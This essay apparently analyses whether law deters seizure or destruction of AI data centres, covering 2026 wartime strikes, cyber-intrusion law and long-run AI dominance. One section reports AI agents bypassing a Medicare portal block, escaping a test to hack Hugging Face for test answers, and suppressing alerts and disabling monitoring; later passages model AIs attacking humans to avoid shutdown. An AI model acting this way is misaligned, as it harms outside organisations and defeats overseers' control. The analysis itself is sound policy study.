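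No public evidence supports the claim. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds nothing to establish that these sites were contributing to military operations. American rules also generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises otherwise. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore decline to judge whether the strikes were lawful, but say they were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the attacks as likely war crimes, but acknowledges that information is insufficient.

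No court case over the data centres appears to have followed. An Oracle data centre in Dubai was damaged a month later, according to the Modern War Institute, and Iran went further in its threats by declaring 18 large technology companies legitimate targets. Like the reasoning about Wildberries, a list of companies is flawed because it does not establish what any particular building is used for.

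### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. A strike on 23 September cut off about 100,000 households in the Kyiv area. According to CNews, the Russian defence ministry claimed that three of the targets had military uses: the De Novo data centre processed intelligence, New-Telco exchanged the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and United DC provided international links for Ukraine's intelligence services. If these claims are true, the uses could meet the first test.

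Other Russian statements weaken that case. Meduza reported on 8 October 2026 that Russia had described the strikes as a "forced digital detox". Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine's Military Command* (2026) reports that a retired colonel told Russian state media the strikes would disrupt the economy as well as the army, and would influence Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Economic pressure and bargaining leverage are not military advantages under Article 52(2).

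Ukraine answered by hitting three sites of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in four days.

| Date in October | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Complete shutdown of a site with two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers |
| 9 | Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Shutdown of the site with the third supercomputer; more than 80 services disrupted |

The damage spread inside the buildings because Yandex cooled its servers with outside air. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, citing an investigation by the Russian outlet T-invariant, reports that soot entered the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take six months, and replacing the Nvidia chips under sanctions could take years. Ukrainian drones later struck an unfinished data centre belonging to the bank Sberbank and one belonging to the social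 media company VK.

President Volodymyr Zelensky justified the strikes as reciprocity, saying "We always respond in kind," according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. Reciprocity is not a legal defence here, because Article 52 also bans reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show a military use at each site. Ukrainian analysts argue that such strikes weaken Russian command systems, and the Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry. But The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether the data centre or the plant was the intended target.

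Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, a version of a Politico report, cites a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI who thinks the attacks probably broke the law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, accepts that running military AI could make a data centre a lawful target but thinks hosting propaganda bots could not. A Russian foreign ministry envoy called the strikes terrorist, according to Lenta.ru (2026). President Trump urged Ukraine to stop attacking oil refineries because of fuel prices, then asked both sides to spare energy infrastructure. His reported appeals did not cover data centres, which Russia was still hitting in December.

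One pro-war Russian blogger said that both sides had treated data centres as an informal red line until Putin crossed it. If he is right, fear of retaliation protected these sites for more than four years, and Russia gave up that protection even though, by one estimate, about 80% of its own data centres are around Moscow. But his is only one account, and perhaps neither side thought data centres were worth attacking with drones before 2026.

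### Infrastructure that Russia captured and used

No army is publicly known to have captured an AI data centre and then run it. The closest evidence comes from other infrastructure in occupied Ukraine.

Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept operating it under armed guard. In October Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property and put a subsidiary of the state company Rosatom in charge. The Hague Regulations would have let Russia administer the plant but not take ownership of it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to demand the plant's return, but Russia did not give it back.

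The plant had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Its last working reactor stopped supplying power in September 2022, and no reactor had restarted by the end of 2025. Fighting repeatedly cut the plant's power lines, the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water, and many staff left. Russia still benefited, because Ukraine lost the electricity and Russia gained a bargaining chip. The American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have split the plant's output equally between the two countries.

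Russia had more success with internet networks. Within about three months of capturing Kherson, it had rerouted the region's traffic through a Crimean company connected to Russia's state operator, Rostelecom. Soldiers threatened some providers into cooperating. The Hague Regulations allow an occupier to seize transmission equipment, so the threats, and the censorship and surveillance that followed, are easier to condemn than the seizure. Ukraine retook the city by force that November, before any peace treaty under which Russia might have paid compensation.

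The networks were easier to use because they needed little more than a new connection to Russia and some local technicians. An AI cluster would fall in between. It is much safer to restart than a reactor, but it needs comparable care over power and cooling, and its owner may be able to lock it. Russian troops had a similar problem with locking, on a smaller scale, in 2022, when they took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of it to Chechnya, then found that someone had disabled it remotely.

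### How the rules against plunder developed

*Prohibiting Plunder* (2007), by the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz, gives the fullest account of how such rules change. It studies art and other cultural treasures, which conquerors once took routinely. In his theory, existing rules never settle every case, so some acts start disputes. Governments then argue from precedents, and the outcome changes the rule that people bring to the next dispute.

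After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the allies made France return much of the art it had taken, where earlier victors might have kept it. The Hague Regulations made the protection of cultural property a treaty rule. After the Nazis looted Europe's collections, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Alfred Rosenberg, whose organisation had done much of the looting. A 1954 convention added detailed duties to protect cultural property.

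Sandholtz explains persuasively how governments came to condemn plunder, but his history is weaker evidence that condemnation prevents it. The worst looting came more than 30 years after the 1907 regulations, and the returns of looted art in 1815 and after 1945 required the looter's military defeat. The Soviet Union, which won, kept many of the artworks it had taken from Germany, and Russia declared them state property in 1998. Russian forces emptied much of Kherson's art museum before retreating in 2022.

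His theory suggests that the arguments over the 2026 strikes will shape the rules for computing. Iran and Russia both claimed that their targets served the enemy's forces, so they still publicly accepted that a strike needs a military reason. But if other governments don't challenge weak claims, the next attacker will have a precedent for justifying a strike on weak grounds. O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, already expects states to regard data centres as legitimate strategic targets.

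### Why states have struck data centres and not taken them

Iran had no realistic way to land troops in the Emirates and hold a data centre there, and Ukraine could not send an army to Vladimir, east of Moscow, though drones could reach both places. The chance of gaining working control, P in the deterrence condition, was close to zero, so capture was not worth attempting whether or not the law allowed it. Both governments also wanted to hurt an opponent, which did not require working machines.

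Russia has had better opportunities to capture data centres, since it occupies a large part of Ukraine. But the territory it took contained no known large AI cluster, and the Lieber Institute's account of the Ukrainian defence ministry's legal views notes that Ukraine had moved its most critical data centres to other European countries. Russia's conduct at Zaporizhzhia gives little reason to think the Hague Regulations would have stopped it from keeping a cluster if it had captured one.

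Law is a poor explanation for why governments have tended to bomb data centres rather than capture them. It permits the capture of any data centre that an army may bomb, and it is stricter about destroying a shared site than about occupying one. If governments were choosing mainly by legality, they would have captured more and bombed less. They might choose capture where an army is already advancing through the area around a cluster, because the army could reach the machines and bombing would destroy equipment it could use.

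## Taking over computers by intrusion

An intruder can take control of a computing cluster from another continent, whereas an army has to reach it first. Someone with an administrator's access can run their own programs, lock out the staff or demand a ransom. Taking every chip would alert the operators within minutes, so a patient intruder might use only a few per cent of them. Even that is riskier than stealing a model's weights, which is over once the file is copied. An intruder who uses the chips has to stay connected and keep drawing power, which gives the defenders more chances to notice.

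### Which intrusions break international law

Under the prevailing view, the UN Charter's ban on force covers a cyber operation only if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Remotely destroying a data centre's cooling system might qualify, but running unauthorised work on its chips would not. A separate rule forbids states from intervening in each other's affairs by coercion. A state would break that rule if it locked another government's computing cluster and demanded a change in foreign policy, but not if it secretly used the cluster, because that involves no coercion.

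Whether quiet use is legal therefore depends on a dispute about sovereignty. Some governments treat sovereignty as a rule that a state breaks simply by entering computers on another state's territory, while others see it only as a principle behind more specific rules. Kurosaki divides governments into three camps. He writes about stolen weights and corrupted training data, so the last column of the table below extends his account to hijacked machines.

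| Position | Supporters | Is quiet use of a foreign cluster unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a state violates sovereignty | France, the African Union | Yes |
| Access violates sovereignty if it causes damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions | Japan and most Western states | Only if the owner loses enough |
| No commitment to sovereignty as a separate rule | Britain, the United States | Only if it breaks another rule, such as non-intervention |

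Under the middle position, an intruder who slowed the owner's training run might cause a loss of functionality, but one who used idle chips probably would not.

Kurosaki explains these positions by what each government stands to gain. A strict rule protects a country's own networks but also makes its spying on foreign networks unlawful. Most of the African Union's 55 members are targets far more often than intruders, so the rule restricts little of what they do. British and American agencies regularly enter foreign systems without damaging them, and their governments want them to be able to continue.

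AI gives Britain and the United States more to protect. Britain now calls AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset, and in 2025 the United States briefly controlled exports of advanced model weights. When intruders took the background records of more than 21 million people from an American government office in 2015, a former CIA director called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks governments would find the theft of model weights harder to dismiss, because the thief gains the capability itself. He expects customary law to move towards the strict rule.

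That shift is uncertain, because AI also makes intrusion more rewarding, which makes the freedom to intrude more valuable. The strict rule's supporters don't always obey it. China and Russia both invoke sovereignty over their own networks, but other governments often accuse them of violating it abroad. Kurosaki replies that a state which breaks a rule and denies doing so leaves the rule's authority intact. Even if the rule remains valid, it deters very little if states break it whenever they can deny doing so.

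The strict rule would still widen the choice of penalties by letting victims answer quiet intrusions with countermeasures as well as steps such as expelling diplomats.

The United Nations has tried to fill the gap with voluntary norms. In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 norms, and the General Assembly asked all states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts or intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Hijacking a cluster but keeping it running smoothly might not count as damage. Breaking a voluntary norm also does not in itself justify countermeasures.

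National criminal law is clearer. Unauthorised access can be a crime under both the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act, even if the intruder damages nothing. But these laws apply to people, and the police cannot easily arrest someone whose own government ordered the intrusion.

### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In August 2015, the press reported that the United States was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. A month later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

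The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that their intrusions fell from over 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to public exposure of the hackers, and some groups may have become harder to detect.

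The improvement did not last. In November 2018 an official at the US National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement, and a month later prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers. A specific threat against a government that valued its trade with America may have reduced one kind of intrusion for a few years. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage or the use of hijacked machines.

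That use has continued. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices, which it said a Chinese company ran for state-linked hackers. The operation immediately deprived the hackers of the machines. The Treasury sanctioned the company more than three months later, in January 2025.

### Indictments, sanctions and ordinary criminals

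Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in 2018 that the American policy of indicting Chinese hackers had failed, because the thefts continued and the defendants stayed out of reach. Supporters reply that an indictment makes evidence public and limits where its targets can travel. In July 2025, for example, Italian police at Milan airport arrested a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accused of hacking for the Chinese state. Neither argument shows how many hackers the charges deterred.

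Sanctions can make hacking less profitable without ending it. After the United States sanctioned the Russian ransomware group Evil Corp in 2019, Americans could no longer legally pay its ransoms. According to the security company Mandiant, hackers linked to the group switched to other ransomware, probably to hide who would receive the money.

Researchers have better evidence about ordinary criminals, because they can observe many attacks. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues set up hundreds of computers for intruders to break into, some of which displayed a legal warning after the break-in. The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or break in less often. On repeat visits, it had less effect on intruders when the computer had more bandwidth. If intruders take more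 risks for better machines, a warning would do little to protect an AI cluster.

*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, studied police action against websites that sell attacks meant to overwhelm other sites with traffic. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. But an FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with taking many of these websites offline, cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks.

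Criminals have hijacked valuable computing capacity too. In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres shut down after break-ins, and a security team for the region's research computers linked some of the intrusions to cryptocurrency mining. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had spent months mining cryptocurrency on companies' AI clusters. These criminals risked prison in most countries, but they probably didn't expect to be caught. The American think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in 1,000 reported cybercrimes led to an arrest.

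### How doubtful attribution weakens the threat

An intruder faces a penalty only if someone detects the intrusion, identifies who was behind it and then acts. The chance of a penalty, R in the deterrence condition, is therefore

R = D × A × W

where D is the chance of detection, A the chance that investigators can then identify the intruder convincingly, and W the chance that a government or court then imposes a penalty. In an invented case, D and A are each 50% and W is 40%, so R is 10%. An intruder who expects to gain $10 million worth of machine time for $1 million of effort would be deterred only by a penalty above $90 million. If investigators could always identify the intruder, $45 million would be enough.

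According to Help Net Security, attacks through networks leave less evidence of who acted than drones or missiles do. Intruders also plant false clues, as when the Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their software look North Korean. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks international law itself, so a cautious government may wait for better evidence.

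Identifying the machine that launched an attack doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct mainly if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. If a company's AI agent entered a foreign government's computers by itself, as happened to Australia in 2026, the victim would have little basis for countermeasures against the company's home state.

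### When AI agents broke into outside systems

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent from some of the information and that the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

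A larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI found that the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. California's later complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer data sets.

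Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In both OpenAI cases, the reported gain was information rather than lasting control of other people's computers. The closest thing to a seizure of computing capacity allegedly happened inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's claim that agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. No court has tested this claim.

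OpenAI was slow to notice both intrusions. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company did not notice the Hugging Face attack until well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The agency overlooked the email until the next day. In the earlier invented example, someone who controlled a whole cluster for 83 days would collect about 9% of its total yield.

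### The legal consequences so far

American officials have relied mainly on laws about business conduct. In August, 15 states led by Iowa sent OpenAI a letter demanding answers and saying the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena in an investigation based on consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

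California went further and sued on 16 November.

| Who acted | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | State consumer protection law | Investigation announced |
| US Senate subcommittee members | Congressional oversight | Letters sent |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Suit filed, no ruling |
| Australia | Computer crime law considered | No criminal investigation; new laws planned |

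The California suit avoids the question of whether an AI system can commit a crime. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth before safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

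California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any related profits, and these requests are probably more serious threats.

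In Australia, the government asked a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. They did not say that the intrusion was lawful. Prosecution would still be difficult because many computer crime laws punish people who intend to gain unauthorised access. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, which is not a legal person, and its developer may have intended only that it look up some statistics.

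The government has accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the intrusion. Australia also plans penalties for companies that do not report incidents quickly. These penalties could matter as much as the offence, since a developer that expects a lawsuit over every incident it admits has a reason to stop looking for incidents.

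### Deterring the developer and deterring the system

Fines and lawsuits can influence a company because it has money, a reputation and managers who want to avoid penalties. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Nobody had yet sued it over the Hugging Face attack, but 15 states had written to it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The legal threat may have contributed to the decision, although the embarrassment and the danger of another attack were also good reasons to slow down.

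An AI system has no property to lose, and the prospect of a fine affects its choices only if its training has made it avoid such outcomes. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were apparently pursuing a better test result, and nothing suggests that they weighed it against OpenAI's legal liability. A developer could threaten to retrain or shut down a system that misbehaves, but a system inclined to avoid those outcomes might learn to hide its behaviour. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

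Deterrence by denial doesn't depend on what the system cares about. In Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts ranked detailed limits on what agents may do in outside systems as the third most important priority for AI security. They also wanted developers to prepare for AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell related security services, although independent reviewers checked the recommendations.

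### Building agents that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would do anything for the people they serve, without a human employee's fear of prison. They would therefore give AI systems legal duties, but not necessarily legal rights. Governments could require developers to show that an agent follows the law before using it in sensitive work, instead of relying only on lawsuits after it causes harm.

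A law-following agent would avoid unauthorised access regardless of the chance of getting caught, so the agent's own compliance would not depend on whether anyone could attribute an intrusion to it. In simple cases it would need little legal knowledge. The Medicare portal had refused the agent's requests, and an agent that respected the refusal would have stopped there.

Harder cases would require legal judgement. The law of its own country might permit an agent working for an intelligence service to enter a foreign cluster, while the law of the country where the cluster is located forbids it. Criminal offences also often depend on what a person knew or intended, so developers would need a substitute for knowledge and intent that they could test in a machine.

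More fundamentally, it is unclear whether developers can train this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's agents left their test environment, which OpenAI did not intend. An agent that ignores a technical limit might also ignore a legal one, especially in a situation unlike those in its training.

Even an agent that always obeyed the law would protect computing capacity only as well as the law does. It might refuse to break into a competitor's cluster but help a government requisition the same cluster under a valid decree. If Russian officials ordered a takeover under Decree 604, the agent might carry it out more efficiently than the data centre's own staff.

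## Whether these restraints hold against an actor far ahead in AI

Russia could take over foreign companies with little fear of further penalties, because other governments had already imposed most of the penalties they could. A state or company far ahead in AI might be just as hard to punish, because it would no longer need much from anyone else. Nobody has yet had a lead that large, so arguments about its effects rest on economic models, game theory and historical comparisons.

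### The argument from declining dependence

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Most legal penalties withhold something the taker gets from others, such as trade, replacement chips or staff willing to run the machines.
2. A large AI lead reduces the taker's need for these things, because AI systems can do the work of foreign suppliers and reluctant staff.
3. The same lead makes computing capacity more valuable to the taker, because better AI gets more work out of each chip.
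4. Law therefore restrains an actor least when that actor has most to gain from a seizure.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies similar reasoning to promises about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. The United States could promise China not to abuse the dominance that ASI might bring. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had that dominance, because normal international pressure would no longer work.

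In the earlier invented example of a $30 billion site, the expected penalty had to exceed $11 billion to deter a seizure. Suppose the taker expects a penalty of $12 billion and therefore holds back. If an AI lead then doubles the site's value to the taker, the expected penalty must exceed $26 billion. If the lead also makes the taker three-quarters less vulnerable, the expected penalty falls to $3 billion. Either change alone would make the seizure worthwhile.

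The record broadly supports the claim that penalties work because the taker depends on whoever imposes them, as the Dutch retreat over Nexperia after China's export ban suggests. But some restraints work even if the taker needs nothing from abroad. Truman returned the steel mills he had seized because an American court ruled against him. Courts in a state that leads in AI would keep that power unless AI replaced the people who carry out their orders, a risk that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. A victim with nuclear weapons could also retaliate, and Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of those weapons.

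A lead in AI may not reduce a country's dependence on other countries, at least at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a leader that cut itself off would have to rediscover what foreign suppliers already know. AI that does cognitive work is also most useful when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the leading country. The leader's gains from trade might therefore grow for some years before robots and new factories made it self-sufficient.

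During those years, however, other countries would also come to depend on the leader. A government whose hospitals and armed forces ran on the leader's AI would hesitate to impose sanctions over a seized data centre. The chance of a penalty (R in the deterrence condition) could therefore fall well before the loss a penalty would cause the leader (L). This dependence is probably a more serious problem for law than the leader's self-sufficiency, because it could arise much earlier.

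Whether a lead makes a seized site more or less valuable depends on what the leader wants. A leader that wants more computing capacity can probably build or rent it, so it gains little from theft. But if it wants to stay ahead of a rival, seizing the rival's chips both adds to its own capacity and reduces the rival's.

Even a dominant state might decide that a seizure was not worth the losses. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that also lets the state win with almost no losses. A state with only the first kind of advantage would still divert resources from its own growth, lose trade and perhaps risk some of its cities.

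### Outgrowing the rest without taking anything

A state leading in AI might not need to seize anything. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an article he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without breaking any international norm.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do most work, because a country could then invest its output in making more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

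Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. The table applies it to an invented pair of economies that do not trade with each other.

| k × t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.010 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 0.015 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.016 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter, and Davidson estimates that an increase in share like Britain's during the industrial revolution would raise that to about 70%.

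He worries most about the objection that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader discovered, so the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

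A government confident of outgrowing its rivals would have little reason to risk a war over one data centre. But the need for more than half of world output could also create a motive for seizure. A state with 45% of world output would reach 51% by taking 6 percentage points from its rivals. States about to fall behind would have a motive too, because their chance of seizing or destroying the leader's machines would be shrinking. Davidson sets military intervention aside, so his argument cannot show that the transition would be peaceful.

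He also considers whether a single company could do this. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots and double them every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He thinks this is not absurd but unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

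If Davidson is right, governments could enforce every rule against seizure and still end up under the economic dominance of one state.

### The fear of being next

Davidson raises another objection to his own argument. If 51 of 100 equal economic players join together to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who foresee this might refuse to join the first coalition.

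Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that the fear of further expropriation is a reason to respect property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of about $1 trillion in property and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who fear expropriation stop working and investing. He cites Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, although a civil war was also under way.

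Assadi applies this reasoning to AI systems. If AIs could own property, one that helped expropriate humans would weaken the rules protecting its own assets. This would give it a reason for restraint even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned.

Russia offers some support for this, since it extended temporary administration from foreign owners to Russian ones within about three years. But the nationalisations of the 1960s and 1970s are evidence against it, because many of the governments that took over foreign firms kept protecting their own citizens' property. Expropriation may frighten only people who think they belong to the same group as the victims.

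Assadi recognises that his argument would fail in several situations. A single AI that quickly surpassed everyone else would have nobody to reassure. AI systems that were extremely good at coordinating could agree to rob humans and still trust each other, or agree that only AIs may own property. He personally estimates a 5–10% chance of the kind of rapid self-improvement that might produce a single dominant AI.

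### What contracts could change

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have property rights, but they start from a different problem. They model a conflict of goals between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner can switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humans first, and humans have a reason to act before it does.

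| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side leaves it alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, and any others in the same order would give the same result.

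Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI without rights doesn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down and so has nothing more to lose. A promise by both sides not to fight wouldn't deter an attack either, because no court would be left to enforce it if the attack succeeded.

However, courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assume that each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and that the sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. To make such trades possible, they would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI that can buy computing time lawfully also gains less from stealing it.

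Their calculation ignores discounting, the lower value people place on later gains. If a party discounts each later trade by a fraction d, endless trade is worth 3/d to it, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week. A party that discounts later gains more than this would still attack.

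Trade also leaves the danger of mutual suspicion. A party that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If X is the total value of trade, and a party must choose once between trading and attacking, it should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other side will also trade exceeds

1,000 / (X − 4,000)

After 1,667 trades, the required confidence is 99.9%. It falls to 50% if both sides expect 2,000 trades, and to 17% with about 3,333. Contract rights can therefore make peace possible, but only if both sides also expect a long relationship.

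There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies concern people of similar ability, each of whom needed at least some of the others.

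Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could remain useful even if AI became better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could finish herself in half an hour, because that half hour would cost her $500 in fees. This explains why a more capable party would trade with a weaker one rather than ignore it, but not why it would trade rather than take the weaker party's land, power stations and chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans.

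### Why the strong might leave out the weak

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems could trust one another without respecting human property. They point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer will rob his neighbours. AI systems could likewise protect each other's property while taking ours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people ignored the property of other human cultures until fairly recently.

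Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the humans there would take control, though nobody can predict how. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty. If so, they would not have to treat the robbery of humans as a warning about how another AI would behave.

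Assadi replies that humans, unlike mice and hens, can talk to AI systems and bargain with them. He also doubts that AI systems will easily verify each other, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system. A far more sophisticated party does not always rob a less sophisticated one. Amazon, for example, does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach.

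The comparison with Amazon and the ice cream seller is weaker than it looks, because both are subject to a state stronger than either of them. The history of empires is a closer comparison. Assadi notes that the British left some Indian royal houses with their lands until 1948, so conquerors don't always take everything. But he accepts that settlers in Tasmania destroyed a society that had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonial record Goettlich describes also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since the restraint he found protected only other European states.

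This suggests that a powerful actor's respect for property may depend on whether it counts the owner as an equal. A state far ahead in AI might leave another great power's data centres alone but take over a small country's. For AI systems, Assadi's argument is most likely to hold if the transition is gradual and they share courts, companies and contracts with people during it.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

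If law is too weak, rivals could try to stop anyone from getting that far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the building.

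*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the main AI powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance, because each can sabotage the others' projects. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger.

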